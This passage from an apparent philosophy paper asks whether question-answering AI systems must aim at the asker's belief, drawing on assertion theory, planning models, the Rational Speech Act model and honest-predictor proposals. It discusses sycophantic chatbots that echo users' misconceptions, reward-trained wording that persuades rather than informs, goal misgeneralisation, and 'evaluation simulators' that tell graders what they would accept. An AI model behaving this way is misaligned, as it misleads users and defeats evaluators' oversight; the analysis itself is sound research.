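(a) chatbots don't understand what they produce, because text teaches them only how words go with other words;

(b) they have no beliefs or intentions, and so can no more assert a sentence than ants that happen to spell one out in the sand;

(c) they can't think about the beliefs of the people they talk to, as Grice's account requires;

(d) the norms of assertion don't apply to them in the way that they apply to speakers.

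Williams and Bayne reply that chatbots meet each requirement in part. Blind people can partly understand the word "red", and many models now take in images and sound as well as text. As evidence of something like belief, they cite Marks and Tegmark, who found patterns of internal activity in two LLaMA models that tracked whether a statement was true. Shifting this activity made the models treat false statements as true and true ones as false. Another group found internal states that trigger a task, such as translating from English into Spanish. These states may work a little like intentions, but they are still far from an intention about what a user will believe. Williams and Bayne concede more to the third objection, because studies up to 2024 found that models' reasoning about people's minds was at best brittle.

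Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, develop the objection about norms. They hold that an asserter must produce outputs with descriptive functions, meaning roughly that the outputs have the function of being true or informative, and that others must be able to sanction it. A model trained only to predict text fails the first requirement. Further training for correct or well-grounded answers may enable a model to meet it, but not the second. As Williams and Bayne explain their view, sanctions are possible only if

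(i) other people keep track of the asserter's credibility;

(ii) the asserter is sensitive to this;

(iii) losing credibility is bad for the asserter.

Users keep track of how reliable a chatbot is, and training on human ratings may make it sensitive to their assessments. Butlin and Viebahn argue that this isn't enough to make its outputs assertions. They imagine a thermometer that has a button for reporting wrong readings, and that cleans and recalibrates itself after enough presses. Its readings still don't seem to be assertions, and pressing the button doesn't seem to be a sanction. They think a system could have something to lose only if it was conscious or cared about something, and they see little reason to think current models meet either condition.

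Butlin and Viebahn don't require an asserter to want anyone to believe a particular claim. But their last condition should interest a designer who wants a system that doesn't influence its users. A speaker's credibility depends on what other people believe about the speaker, so a system that minded losing credibility would have a stake in those beliefs and might have a reason to hide its mistakes. The designer may therefore prefer a system that isn't a full asserter.

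### Proxies, make-believe and proto-assertion

When a machine answers, perhaps somebody else makes the assertion. Philip Nickel compares artificial speech to the words of an eight-year-old whose father sends her to buy flour and is responsible for what she says. In *What Might Machines Mean?* (2022), J. G. Michel and Green, who explained assertion by openly shown commitments, discuss an AI system that issues traffic fines for a police department. The department implicitly endorses whatever the system puts out. The information point could work in the same way. If the railway stands behind every answer the information point gives, then the railway tells the traveller that the 9:15 is cancelled, and any aim of producing belief is the railway's.

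Williams and Bayne object that nobody has endorsed the answers of a general-purpose chatbot in this way. They add a dilemma from Butlin and Viebahn. A proxy who reads a script makes no assertion of her own, but a spokesperson who decides what to say for a client does, because she asserts things about what the client believes. She therefore needs the abilities of an ordinary asserter. Chatbots seem to do more than read from a script, but treating them as spokespeople brings back all four objections.

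Fintan Mallory suggests instead that people who converse with chatbots are playing a game of make-believe. The chatbot is a prop, like a cardboard box that children treat as a fire engine. Williams and Bayne reply that Mallory's account leaves no deep difference between a chatbot and a calculator. Cappelen and Dever take the opposite approach in *Making AI Intelligible* (2021), proposing to remove features peculiar to humans from theories of content and assertion so that the theories fit machines. Williams and Bayne point out that Cappelen and Dever have not worked out such a theory of assertion or shown that it would be better than existing ones.

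Their own proposal compares learning to assert with learning to walk. A child who manages a few unsteady steps is not quite a walker, but she is becoming one. The child who says "Zoo!" makes what they call a proto-assertion, which has only some of the features of an assertion, or has them only to a degree. They think chatbots are proto-asserters too, with a different mix of abilities. Green and Michel had denied that speech acts come in degrees, arguing that asserting, betting and promising are "qualitative rather than quantitative notions". Both sides could be partly right, since a person can gradually become able to bet even if on each occasion she either makes a bet or doesn't.

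If Williams and Bayne are right that chatbots can come close to asserting, a chatbot could still become much more like an asserter without becoming more like the teller Grice described, who aims at the hearer's belief. Chatbots come closest to asserting in the way they defend, explain and withdraw claims, and the evidence that they think about a user's beliefs is much weaker.

### Whether an asserter must respect the hearer

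In *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, Almotahari (2025) argues that language models can't assert even if they have beliefs. The argument draws on Grice's later work, which treats conversation as a cooperative activity. Cooperative speakers take proper account of what the hearer wants from the conversation and act accordingly. Almotahari calls this attitude discursive respect and holds that people who receive it in a joint activity ought to return it.

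Suppose I ask a stranger at a station whether she needs help, then walk off while she is answering. I have treated her badly. But a user who closes the browser tab while a chatbot is answering owes it no apology. Almotahari infers that the chatbot has no discursive respect for the user, because if it did, the user would owe it the same respect. It is therefore not a cooperative speaker. Asserting, in Almotahari's technical sense, requires the ability to pass on knowledge as cooperative speakers do, so the chatbot can't assert.

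Very young children don't assert anything in this sense either, though people can learn from what they say. Almotahari allows that an adult may show discursive respect to a small child who owes none in return, because the adult does most of what the conversation requires. This exception seems to weaken the argument, since a model that knows far more about trains than the traveller does might play the adult's part and likewise be owed nothing. Almotahari could reply that the traveller, unlike the child, is able to return the respect, and that models aren't owed it because disrespect can't hurt them. But a clerk whom nobody could insult might still take great care over travellers' questions, so being easily hurt has little to do with trying to get things right for somebody.

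### Whether models keep track of beliefs

Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, tested whether language models connect assertion with belief, using G. E. Moore's puzzle about sentences such as "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is." They built such sentences from 200 propositions and gave them to 12 models. Overall, like people, the models judged them less sensible than ordinary sentences but more sensible than contradictions.

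The models' answers also depended on whether the speaker was asserting the sentence. In one version, a pupil reads "The side gate is closed" aloud from a worksheet and adds that she doesn't believe it. Models that reasoned before answering accepted the Moorean sentence 53 percentage points more often in this version than when she asserted it, and models that didn't reason accepted it 40 points more often. For ordinary sentences, the differences were only 6 and 15 points, respectively.

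Zheng and colleagues then tested whether the models reach these judgements by thinking about the speaker. They asked each model what a person in a given state of mind would say, and separately what state of mind might lie behind a given remark. The two sets of answers often didn't match. One example is a woman who has seen good evidence that a glass skywalk is safe but can't bring herself to believe it. Many of the models judged that she would say it wasn't safe, and would not say, "The skywalk is safe, but I don't believe it is." Yet when given that sentence, they judged that someone like her might have said it. The researchers conclude that the models had learned the puzzle as a fact about sentences. They tested 11 open-weight models and Claude Haiku 5.5, and note that larger proprietary models may differ.

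This experiment is about how models interpret other people's remarks, but the argument about answering systems depends on whether a model considers the user's beliefs when it chooses what to say. Zheng and colleagues cite a 2025 study of whether models can tell belief from knowledge and fact, and a 2026 study of false-belief reasoning in 41 open-weight models. Such tests measure what a model can work out about beliefs, and a model could pass all of them without ever choosing an answer in order to change what someone believes.

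The clearest sign that users' opinions affect models' answers is sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, describe research from 2024 in which chatbots often repeated users' misconceptions and backed away from correct answers when users challenged them. This is nearly the reverse of what premise (3) describes. A system with Grice's intention would try to get a traveller to believe its answer. If she says that the 9:15 is surely running, a sycophantic system instead changes its answer to agree with her.

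A more direct experiment would keep the question and the state of the trains fixed and vary whom the traveller says she trusts. A system that aimed to be believed would mention the station staff to a traveller who trusts staff and the data feed to one who trusts computers, even if it had better evidence. It would also stop adding support once she said she was convinced.

### Answers without a teller

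Stone and Stojnić separate what a chatbot's sentences mean from what the chatbot means by them. They hold that if a user asks Claude for the capital of Spain and it produces the words "Madrid is the capital of Spain", the sentence has its ordinary meaning and is true. They leave open whether Claude itself means anything. Many philosophers would object that words have meaning only if whoever produces them has communicative intentions, which chatbots seem to lack. Stone and Stojnić accept that chatbots lack these intentions but deny that words need them to have meaning.

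They point out that people's words can also mean something other than what the speaker had in mind. A doctor wants Mary to have her medicine at six. He looks at his watch, points at the room he thinks is hers and tells the nurse, "She should receive her medication in two hours." But his watch has stopped, and Mary has swapped rooms with Jane. A nurse who gives Jane the medicine at the wrong time can fairly say that she followed his instructions.

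Their doubts about chatbots' intentions come from how developers train these systems. Training favours outputs that score highly on a reward model, a program that predicts which responses human raters would prefer. Nothing guarantees that the reward model will consistently favour texts that convey one particular claim, and its scores reflect the raters' overall preferences rather than what the current user believes. It is also unclear how such a score could require the user to be convinced by recognising an intention. These points make Gricean intentions in chatbots doubtful, though they don't rule out a system acquiring aims that nobody put into the score.

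Stone and Stojnić mention an older kind of system, the signs at railway stations that automatically summarise how the trains are running. Designers decide in advance which words go with which data, so the signs get their meaning from the designers' intentions. An information point that fills in the blanks of fixed sentences works the same way, and it makes some sense to say that the railway tells people things through it. But if a language model composes the answers, no designer has chosen the sentence that the traveller reads.

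She can still learn from the sentence that the 9:15 is cancelled. But if telling requires Grice's intention and neither the model nor anyone behind it has that intention, nobody has told her so. Premise (1) is then false of this system, and the argument can't show that the system has her belief as a goal. If we use "tell" loosely enough that the model counts as telling her something, the dilemma about exam answers returns. A defender could apply the argument only to systems that have the intention, but that would assume what the argument was supposed to prove.

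The argument fails, but its conclusion could still be true. Training might give a system the goal of changing its users' beliefs even if it never tells anybody anything. The man who left the handkerchief near the scene of the murder wanted to change the detective's beliefs, though he told him nothing.

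## Formal models of answering, with and without the hearer's belief as the goal

Since the 1970s, researchers have written formal models of how a machine might decide what to say when asked a question. Some make the asker's belief an explicit goal and others don't, so we can compare them to see what that goal adds.

### Answers as steps in a plan

A planning program works backwards from a goal. It looks for an action that would achieve the goal and checks whether the conditions for that action hold. If they don't, it looks for another action that would make them hold. Cohen and Perrault, in *Elements of a Plan-Based Theory of Speech Acts* (1979), made speaking one of the actions such a program can choose. If the goal is for John to be outside the room, he could achieve it by walking out. He has to want to do that, so the program plans to ask him.

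Cohen and Perrault divided getting somebody to believe something into two steps, INFORM and CONVINCE. In *A Plan-Based Analysis of Indirect Speech Acts* (1980), Perrault and Allen revised INFORM and replaced CONVINCE with a different step.

| Step | What must hold beforehand | What holds afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| INFORM (1979) | The speaker believes *p* | The hearer believes that the speaker believes *p* |
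| CONVINCE (1979) | The hearer believes that the speaker believes *p* | The hearer believes *p* |
| INFORM (1980) | The speaker knows *p* | The hearer knows *p* |
| DECIDE TO BELIEVE (1980) | The hearer believes that the speaker wants the hearer to know *p* | The hearer knows *p* |

The INFORM of 1979 resembles Grice's exhibitive utterances, because it succeeds once the hearer thinks that the speaker believes *p*, even if she refuses to believe *p* herself. But Cohen and Perrault expected that a program would usually plan an INFORM in order to get the hearer to believe *p*. Suppose a program's goal is for a traveller to believe that the 9:15 is cancelled. CONVINCE would achieve this, but only if the traveller thinks that the program believes the train is cancelled. INFORM would get her to think so, and the program can perform it because it does believe this. Premise (4) is plainly true of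 this program, because the traveller's belief is the goal of the plan and the other steps are there to produce it.

The same steps can serve other goals. The exam candidate wants her examiner to think that she believes Waterloo was fought in 1815, and INFORM achieves this without CONVINCE. A program whose goal was for the examiner to believe the date would say nothing, because these planners don't add actions whose effects they assume already hold. Cohen and Perrault give a similar case, in which the program gets John to leave by saying "I want you to leave". John only needs to think that the program believes it wants him to leave, so the plan again skips CONVINCE.

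CONVINCE is very crude, since it makes hearers believe whatever the speaker seems to believe. Cohen and Perrault acknowledged that hearers may first need to know the speaker's reasons, and perhaps the reasons for those reasons, and wrote that ideally "a good model of CONVINCE would allow one to plan persuasive arguments". That might worry a designer who doesn't want a system to influence people, because a more realistic model of how people come to believe things gives a program whose goal is the hearer's belief more methods to choose from. The condition on INFORM would stop the program from inventing a signal failure, because it can inform people only of what it believes. It could still mention a real signal failure that had nothing to do with the 9:15.

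The 1980 version is closer to Grice's original analysis, which Perrault and Allen cite. The speaker gets the hearer to recognise that the speaker wants her to know *p*, and the hearer then decides whether to believe it. Perrault and Allen called this second step, DECIDE TO BELIEVE, "admittedly simplistic". They define knowing *p* as believing *p* when *p* is true, but the step doesn't require *p* to be true beforehand. Taken literally, this means a hearer could make a lie true by deciding to believe it.

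These models treat a question as a request for an INFORM. A traveller who asks whether the 9:15 is cancelled can't plan for the clerk to inform her that it *is* cancelled, since she doesn't know what he will say. So both pairs of researchers added the steps INFORMIF, which in the 1980 version leaves the hearer knowing whether *p*, and INFORMREF, for questions such as "When does the train leave?" The goal of changing the traveller's beliefs therefore starts out as her own, and the clerk's answer is a step in her plan.

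The clerk acquires the goal by being helpful. Allen and Perrault, in *Plans, Inference, and Indirect Speech Acts*, describe a program that plays the clerk in a station information booth. When somebody asks, "Do you know when the Windsor train leaves?", it reasons roughly as follows:

(i) she wants to know whether I know the departure time;

(ii) so she probably wants me to know it;

(iii) so she probably wants me to tell her;

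(iv) so she wants to know the departure time.

The program then looks for obstacles in her plan, meaning goals that she can't easily achieve without help. In the reply "Yes, at 3:15", "yes" removes obstacle (i) and "at 3:15" removes (iv). "Yes" alone would be enough if, for example, a parent leaving a child at the station asked the child the same question just to make sure.

The program adopts the goal that the passenger know when the train leaves, whatever the time turns out to be, rather than the goal that she believe it leaves at 3:15. If the train were moved to 3:40, a program with the first goal would tell her the new time, while a program with the second would have a reason to hide the change from her. Still, once the first program has looked up the time, its plan includes a step in which she comes to believe that the train leaves at 3:15. That belief is then a goal too, but only for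 as long as the program takes it to be true.

### Messages between programs

The planners' way of thinking also found its way into a standard for messages between programs. FIPA (2002), the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents, published a library of message types that programs by different makers could use to ask each other questions and answer them. According to the library, a program that sends an "inform" message saying that *p*

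(a) believes *p*;

(b) doesn't believe that the receiver already has a view about whether *p*, even a tentative one;

(c) intends the receiver to come to believe *p*.

The standard calls the receiver's belief the "rational effect" of the message. The receiver may conclude that the sender believes *p* and wants the receiver to believe it too. Whether the receiver then believes *p* depends on how far it trusts the sender. The standard handles yes-or-no questions with "inform-if". Suppose one program asks another whether the town of Lannion is in Normandy. The second program sends an "inform" message saying that the town is in Normandy or that it isn't, depending on which it believes. If it believes neither, it sends a refusal.

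FIPA thus made something very like premise (3) true by definition, since a message that its sender didn't intend the receiver to believe would not be a proper "inform". The definition also has the same trouble with exams as Grice's. The candidate believes that her examiner knows when Waterloo was fought, so under condition (b) she cannot inform him. The library has separate messages, "confirm" and "disconfirm", for receivers who are unsure or who believe the opposite, but the examiner is neither. The man who truthfully tells his neighbours every year that he didn't start the fire would be sending a "disconfirm", so by definition he would intend them to change their minds.

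In practice, programs could use the messages without the intentions. JADE is a platform for building programs that communicate in FIPA's language. The *Jade Semantics Add-on Programmer's guide* says that JADE itself did not explicitly take the messages' meaning into account. The add-on was meant to change this, for example by preventing anyone from sending an "inform" message whose content was an action instead of a proposition. Without it, a developer could have built an information point that sent correctly formatted "inform" messages but kept no record of what any receiver believed.

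### Commitments that an observer can check

Suppose the traveller's phone asks the information point about the 9:15, and the information point replies with an "inform" message saying the train is cancelled, but the train runs. Under FIPA's definition, whether the information point misused the message depends on what it believed and intended when it sent it. The computer scientist Munindar Singh argued in 1998 that this is a bad standard, because nobody outside a program can check its mental states. The railway may not let anyone read its code, and even people who could read it might disagree about which parts, if any, were beliefs.

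Singh proposed defining messages by public commitments instead, and Marco Colombetti and Nicoletta Fornara worked out a version that programs could run, applying the commitment account of assertion to software. In their system, a commitment is a record that lists a debtor, a creditor, what the debtor is committed to, and the commitment's current state. When the information point sends the phone a message that the 9:15 is cancelled, it becomes the debtor of an active commitment to the phone. The commitment is fulfilled if the train doesn't run and violated if it does, and anyone with the messages and a record of the day's trains can tell which.

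A question also creates a commitment, but it is not in force until the information point accepts it. The information point can also reject it. If it accepts, it must give the phone an answer to fulfil the commitment. This gives it a reason to reply that does not depend on what the phone or its owner will believe.

Singh's argument is convincing about standards but much weaker about assertion, since people can have intentions that nobody else can verify. Speakers can also try to persuade without violating any commitment. An information point that chose its true statements for their effect on travellers would never violate one.

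*Norm Participation Grounds Language* (Schlangen, 2022) distinguishes conforming to a norm from participating in it. A program trained to match human captions conforms if it reliably produces "There is a tiger" when there is one. A participant can also defend the caption when somebody objects that the animal is a leopard, or dispute what people ought to call a tiger. Schlangen argues that the language systems of the time could only conform. Because a system can't suffer the consequences of being wrong, the organisation that deploys it has to take responsibility for its "commitments". Schlangen adds that a search engine presents sources with reputations of their own, whereas using a language model to answer questions directly breaks the link between the answer and those sources.

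### Choosing an informative truth

A commitment to say only what is true still leaves an answerer with many possible answers. Suppose a traveller asks a station clerk about the station's three lifts, all of which are running. If "some" means at least one, then "Some of the lifts are running" and "All of the lifts are running" are both true, but most clerks would give the second answer.

The Rational Speech Act model, developed by Noah Goodman and Michael Frank, explains this choice by its effect on a listener's beliefs. It is the model that Zheng and colleagues used to test whether language models reason about speakers, and it has three parts:

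(i) a literal listener, who rules out every state of affairs in which the sentence is false and changes nothing else;

(ii) a speaker, who prefers sentences that give the literal listener a high credence in the true state;

(iii) a pragmatic listener, who asks which states would have led such a speaker to say what he said.

Let *L*(*s* | *u*) be the literal listener's credence in state *s* after hearing sentence *u*. In state *s*, the speaker says *u* with a probability proportional to exp(*α* log *L*(*s* | *u*)). The speaker's rationality, *α*, measures how strongly he favours sentences that give the listener a higher credence in *s*. Many versions also subtract a penalty for sentences that take more effort. If *α* is 1 and there are no penalties, the exponential cancels the logarithm, and the probability is proportional to the listener's credence.

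Suppose the traveller thinks it equally likely that one, two or three lifts are running, and the clerk can say only "some" or "all". "Some" is true in all three states, so it leaves the literal listener with a credence of 1/3 in each. "All" is true only in the third state, so it gives her a credence of 1 in that state. When all three lifts are running, the clerk therefore says "all" and "some" in the ratio 1 to 1/3, so he says "all" with probability 3/4. A clerk who picked at random among the true sentences would say it with probability 1/2.

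Now suppose the clerk says "some". The pragmatic listener knows that he would certainly have said this if one or two lifts were running, but had only a 1/4 chance of saying it if all three were. Weighting the states by 1, 1 and 1/4 gives her credences of 4/9, 4/9 and 1/9. She is therefore 8/9 confident that at least one lift is out of order, although the sentence doesn't entail this.

A more rational clerk makes this inference stronger, but even the clerk who picks at random supports it to some extent.

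| How the clerk chooses | Probability of saying "all" when all three are running | Listener's credence that all three are running, after "some" |
|---|---|---|
| At random among the true sentences | 1/2 | 1/5 |
| Rationality 1 | 3/4 | 1/9 |
| Rationality 2 | 9/10 | 1/21 |
| Always the strongest true sentence | 1 | 0 |

We can see what the belief term contributes by splitting it in two, as Zheng and colleagues do. If the states are equally likely, the logarithm of the listener's credence in the true state is the sum of two terms. The first is 0 if the sentence is true and minus infinity if it is false, so it rules out false sentences. The second is minus the logarithm of the number of states in which the sentence is true. It is 0 for "all" and −log 3 for "some", so it is higher for sentences that leave fewer possibilities open.

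The clerk could work out both terms from the list of states and the meanings of the sentences, even if nobody were listening. Unlike a real traveller, the literal listener understands every sentence perfectly and never doubts one, so the clerk's answer would score just as well if the real traveller thought he was a liar. The formula therefore measures what somebody would believe if she understood the clerk and trusted him completely, and a clerk can choose his words by that measure without trying to get anybody to believe them.

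### Aiming at a state that isn't the true one

The formula includes the state that the speaker wants the listener to believe in. The standard model uses the true state, but the mathematics doesn't require this. The belief term favours truthful answers only when its target is the true state. Suppose only one lift is running, but the railway wants travellers to think that all three are. If we make three running lifts the target, the clerk says "all" with probability 3/4 however many lifts are running.

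We could require him to say only what is true. With just two sentences to choose from, he would then have to say "some". But suppose he can also say "Not all of the lifts are running", which is true in the first two states. If one lift is running, an informative clerk with rationality 1 weighs "some" at 1/3 and "not all" at 1/2, so he says "not all" with probability 3/5. The persuasive clerk always says "some" instead, because "not all" would reduce the listener's credence in three lifts to zero. When all three lifts are running, the two clerks behave identically, so a traveller who watched them only then couldn't tell them apart.

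The persuasive clerk says only what is true, but he does better if the traveller is mistaken about his goal. If she takes him for an informative clerk, hearing "some" leaves her with a credence of 5/21, or about 0.24, that all three lifts are running. If she knows that he is trying to make her think so, she realises that he would have said "some" whenever he couldn't truthfully say "all", and her credence is only 1/9, or about 0.11.

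### The strongest true answer

The clerk could instead follow a rule that doesn't include the belief term, which is to give the strongest true answer to the question. One answer is stronger than another if it entails the other but not the reverse, as "all" entails "some" when there are lifts. This clerk says "all" whenever it is true, so if the traveller knows that he follows the rule, she can conclude from "some" that at least one lift is out of order. In this example, the rule gives the result that the Rational Speech Act model approaches as the clerk's rationality increases. In his later work on conversation, Grice similarly advised speakers to be as informative as the exchange requires.

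The two approaches differ when neither of two true answers entails the other. Suppose the clerk has time for only one sentence, and could say either that the east lift is running or that the west lift is. The rule doesn't rank these. In the model, the clerk favours true sentences that the traveller thought unlikely, weighting each by 1 divided by her prior credence in it. If she was already 90% sure about the west lift and only 50% sure about the east one, he mentions the east lift with probability 9/14, or about 0.64. Mentioning the east lift seems more helpful, and he needs to know something about her beliefs to choose it.

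Often the question can supply what is missing. If the traveller asks which lifts are running, the strongest true answer covers both, and if she asks about the east lift, it covers that one. If she asks something vague, such as whether the lifts are all right, the clerk has to work out what she wants to know, much as Allen and Perrault's program did with the Windsor train. To do this, he may well have to think about what she already believes. But he would be using her present beliefs to work out her question, and could then apply the rule without considering what she will believe after he answers.

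The rule needs another change, because the clerk may not know which answers are true. If he has seen two lifts moving and hasn't checked the third, the strongest true answer might be "all", but he shouldn't give it. Zheng and colleagues have a version of the model that can handle this. It keeps the term for informativeness but replaces the term for truth with one for permission, which allows a sentence only if the speaker is following a norm of assertion, such as asserting only what one has proper justification for. The clerk would then say that at least two lifts are running, which is the strongest answer he has good grounds for. Both terms concern the sentence and the speaker's position, not the traveller's response.

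The rule can't reproduce the effect of replacing the literal listener in the formula with a real traveller. Suppose all three lifts are running and the clerk says so. Saying it in his ordinary voice would raise a particular traveller's credence to 0.6, and saying it in a soothing voice would raise it to 0.9. The target is the truth, and he says the same true sentence either way. A clerk who follows the rule has no reason to prefer one voice, since the answer is equally strong in both. A clerk with rationality 1 who cares about this traveller's actual credence uses the soothing voice with probability 3/5, and the more rational he is, the more often he uses it.

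## Whether a question-answering system must have the asker's belief as a goal

A clerk who chooses a soothing voice because it gets travellers to believe him has their belief as a goal. Premise (4), that whatever intends a belief has it as a goal, looks trivial for people. It is harder to apply to a machine, whose "goal" may be what its makers wanted, what its training rewarded, or what the machine itself aims at.

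### Four places for a belief aim

Suppose the information point runs on a language model that the railway has trained to answer travellers. We could look for a belief aim in

(a) the designers' intentions, if the engineers wanted travellers to believe the system and stop waiting for cancelled trains;

(b) the training objective, if training rewarded answers that travellers believed;

(c) what the system pursues, if it chooses answers for the beliefs they produce;

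(d) the effect on the asker, if travellers do come to believe the answers.

The argument's conclusion is about (c). A timetable program shows that (a) and (d) can hold without (c). Its engineers wanted to inform people, and its users believe it, but the program only looks up a train and prints the result.

It is easier to confuse (b) with (c). *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) discusses a program that learned to play a video game in which the player collects a coin. Training rewarded the program for getting the coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. When researchers put the coin directly in front of the program, it ignored the coin and ran on to the end. A system that the railway trained to give true answers might likewise have learned to pursue something else that coincided with truth during training.

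### A test for intended outcomes

Ward and colleagues propose a test for what an agent intends. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome of its action if another action would be just as good for the agent once it was guaranteed to cause the same outcome. In their example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. Bob would have no reason to start the fire if he were sure to get the money anyway, but he would still want to start it if the car were sure to be destroyed anyway. So he intends to get the money and only foresees the loss of the car.

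The test also covers means. A robot that fetches coffee intends to get the beans, even if its objective doesn't mention them, because it would skip that step if somebody guaranteed the beans. This supports premise (4), which counts means as goals. So if the conclusion is false, the error is not in premise (4).

We can state a simplified version of the test for answers. Let *S*(*a*) be the expected score of the answer *a* that the system gives, and let *S*(*b* | *o*) be the expected score of another available answer *b* if we hold the outcome *o* as it was after *a*. The system intends *o* if, for some *b*,

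(i) *S*(*a*) ≤ *S*(*b* | *o*);

(ii) this stops being true if we hold only part of *o* fixed, or nothing.

Condition (ii) excludes by-products but allows an agent to have several reasons. For example, Alice gives to charity to help people, to impress her friends and to pay less tax, and none of these reasons alone would be enough to make her give. She intends all three results, but she does not intend to receive the newsletter that the charity sends her.

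Ward and colleagues also prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if the outcome lies on a causal path from the agent's decision to its score, meaning that the decision affects the outcome and the outcome affects the score. An agent doesn't necessarily intend every outcome on such a path, but a designer can rule out an intention by making sure that no such path runs through the outcome.

### Three answers and three scores

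A traveller who badly wants to catch the 9:15 train tells the information point that it must be running, and asks whether it is. The train has been cancelled. Suppose the system can give only three answers, which would affect her as follows.

| Answer | True? | Her credence that the train is cancelled | Her rating out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It is cancelled." | Yes | 0.6 | 3 |
| "This is heartbreaking for anyone with somewhere to be, but it is cancelled." | Yes | 0.9 | 4 |
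| "You're right, it's running. You clearly know your trains." | No | 0.1 | 5 |

If the system's score depends on truth alone, both true answers score 1 and the false one scores 0, whatever the traveller ends up believing, so the score doesn't favour the emotive wording. Suppose the system gives the plain answer, and we ask whether it intends her credence to be 0.6. Holding her credence at 0.6 wouldn't raise the false answer's score. Condition (ii) rules out the comparison with the emotive answer, because that answer already scores 1 without anything held fixed. Neither comparison shows that the system intends her to have that credence.

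This system answers her question and may well convince her, but her belief isn't one of its goals. If such a system is possible, the argument's conclusion is false.

If the score is instead the traveller's final credence in the truth, the emotive answer scores 0.9 and the plain answer 0.6. If we guaranteed a credence of 0.9 after the plain answer, the emotive answer would lose its advantage, so this system does intend her belief. The score would also reward a tone of voice that bypassed her judgement, if that raised her credence further, though a designer might consider the score harmless because it rewards only belief in the truth.

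Premise (3) has yet another aim, which is for the hearer to believe whatever the speaker says. Suppose the asker is sure that the train is either running or cancelled. The false answer then leaves her 0.9 confident in what the system told her. If answers were scored by how strongly she believed them, the false answer would tie with the emotive one and beat the plain one.

If the score is her rating, the false answer scores higher, and the system intends her approval. Whether it also intends her false belief depends on why she likes the answer. If she likes it because she now expects to catch her train, she would also give the plain answer a 5 if she somehow had the same expectation after hearing it, so the system intends the expectation as a means to her approval. But if she just enjoys hearing that she is right, her false belief is a by-product, like the loss of Alice's car.

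Training may also combine these scores. Suppose an answer's total score is *w* times its rating divided by 5, plus 1 point if the answer is true. The plain answer then scores 1 + 0.6*w*, the emotive answer 1 + 0.8*w* and the false answer *w*. The false answer scores highest only if *w* is greater than 5, but the emotive answer scores higher than the plain one for any *w* above zero. A designer who gives approval a tiny weight therefore avoids the lie but still gets the emotive wording.

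### Answers that change the facts

The traveller's belief was not on the path to the truth score because nothing she believes can affect whether the 9:15 is cancelled. But belief in a forecast can affect whether it comes true. Suppose travellers ask whether there will be a long queue for taxis. If the system says there will be, those who believe it hurry to the taxi rank and create one. A dull voice might convince fewer of them and make the forecast less reliable. If the system's score depends on how the queue turns out, the system has a reason to prefer a convincing voice, and that reason would disappear if the travellers' belief were guaranteed. So even a system that aims only at accuracy can acquire the askers' belief as a goal.

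*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI", a system meant to explain the world and answer questions without pursuing goals. One part generates theories from data, and another estimates how probable an answer is. The system would return a probability instead of choosing what to say. Its data and starting assumptions would determine a single correct probability for each properly formed question. It would treat "somebody wrote that the 9:15 is cancelled" and "the 9:15 is cancelled" as separate claims, so that it could learn from what people say without learning to talk as they do.

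*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) develops the part that estimates probabilities. The predictor may work out the consequences of an answer, for example that announcing a long queue would lengthen it, but nothing in training may reward or select a version of the predictor because of those consequences. This also forbids the railway from trying out several finished versions on travellers and keeping the one whose forecasts came true most often. What happens after an answer can be used only as ordinary data in a later round of training.

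A separate program decides what to release, searching for a forecast that will still be right once people have heard it. Suppose travellers who expect a full bus take taxis instead, so that the chance of the bus filling up is 0.8 minus 0.6 times the probability the system announces. Announcing 0.8 would lower the chance to 0.32, so the program announces 0.5, which makes the chance 0.5. With the taxi queue, more than one forecast may come true, and the program must then choose between them using explicit criteria that people can inspect. A belief aim could still influence that choice, but an auditor would know to look for it in the criteria.

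Bengio and colleagues prove an upper limit on the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor. The limit is the product of two quantities:

- the largest share of predictors that are dangerous at any given level of training error;
- the factor by which training could increase that share.

They argue both are small, but only for serious harms that would take many coordinated errors or very large ones. A slight tendency to favour answers that people find believable isn't obviously such a harm, so the limit offers little protection against it. They also give only requirements, not a finished method, for turning ordinary text into the labelled claims that the predictor learns from. Something still has to turn a probability of 0.97 into a sentence for the traveller, and if a language model trained on users' approval does that, it may bring back the emotive wording.

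### When the grader can be wrong

So far we have assumed that whoever awards the truth score knows the truth. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, ask what training can achieve when the evaluator can't observe the facts directly. They call an answer truthful if it matches the facts, and honest if it gives what the system itself considers most probable. An "evaluation simulator" instead gives whatever answer the evaluator would consider true.

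In one of their examples, a model learns to predict whether computer code is correct from an engineer's labels. The training code is simple enough for the engineer to label all of it correctly. A model that had learned to recognise correct code would get the same score as one that had learned to predict the engineer's verdict. They would differ only on code with faults too subtle for the engineer to notice. The theorems, in simplified form, are that

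(a) if the evaluator makes mistakes during training that a system can learn to predict, every system that always gets the best possible score is an evaluation simulator;

If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training that does not favor one equally capable system over another *may* produce an evaluation simulator.

Result (b) doesn't show how likely this is. It also doesn't apply if training favors the honest system, perhaps because researchers can inspect how each system works.

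Friedl and colleagues say their results cover non-agentic systems such as Scientist AI. Bengio and colleagues accept that they have only partly solved the problem. They expect their training to favour theories in which facts explain what people say, because such theories are simpler than a separate account of everybody's statements. If that is right, their training isn't indifferent in the way (b) requires, but they present this expectation as an assumption for experiments to test.

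An evaluation simulator need not be trying to change anyone's mind. If the evaluator reaches a verdict before reading the answer, the answer can only match the evaluator's belief, not change it. But if the evaluator reads the answer first and a well-written answer can change the verdict, the answer can raise its score by changing what the evaluator believes, and a convincing falsehood can score as well as the truth. The railway's graders should therefore check the state of the train before they see the system's answer.

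### Three readings without Grice's intention

Even if language models can't assert anything, travellers need some way to understand what they read on the screen. At least three ways of doing so don't involve an intention to produce belief.

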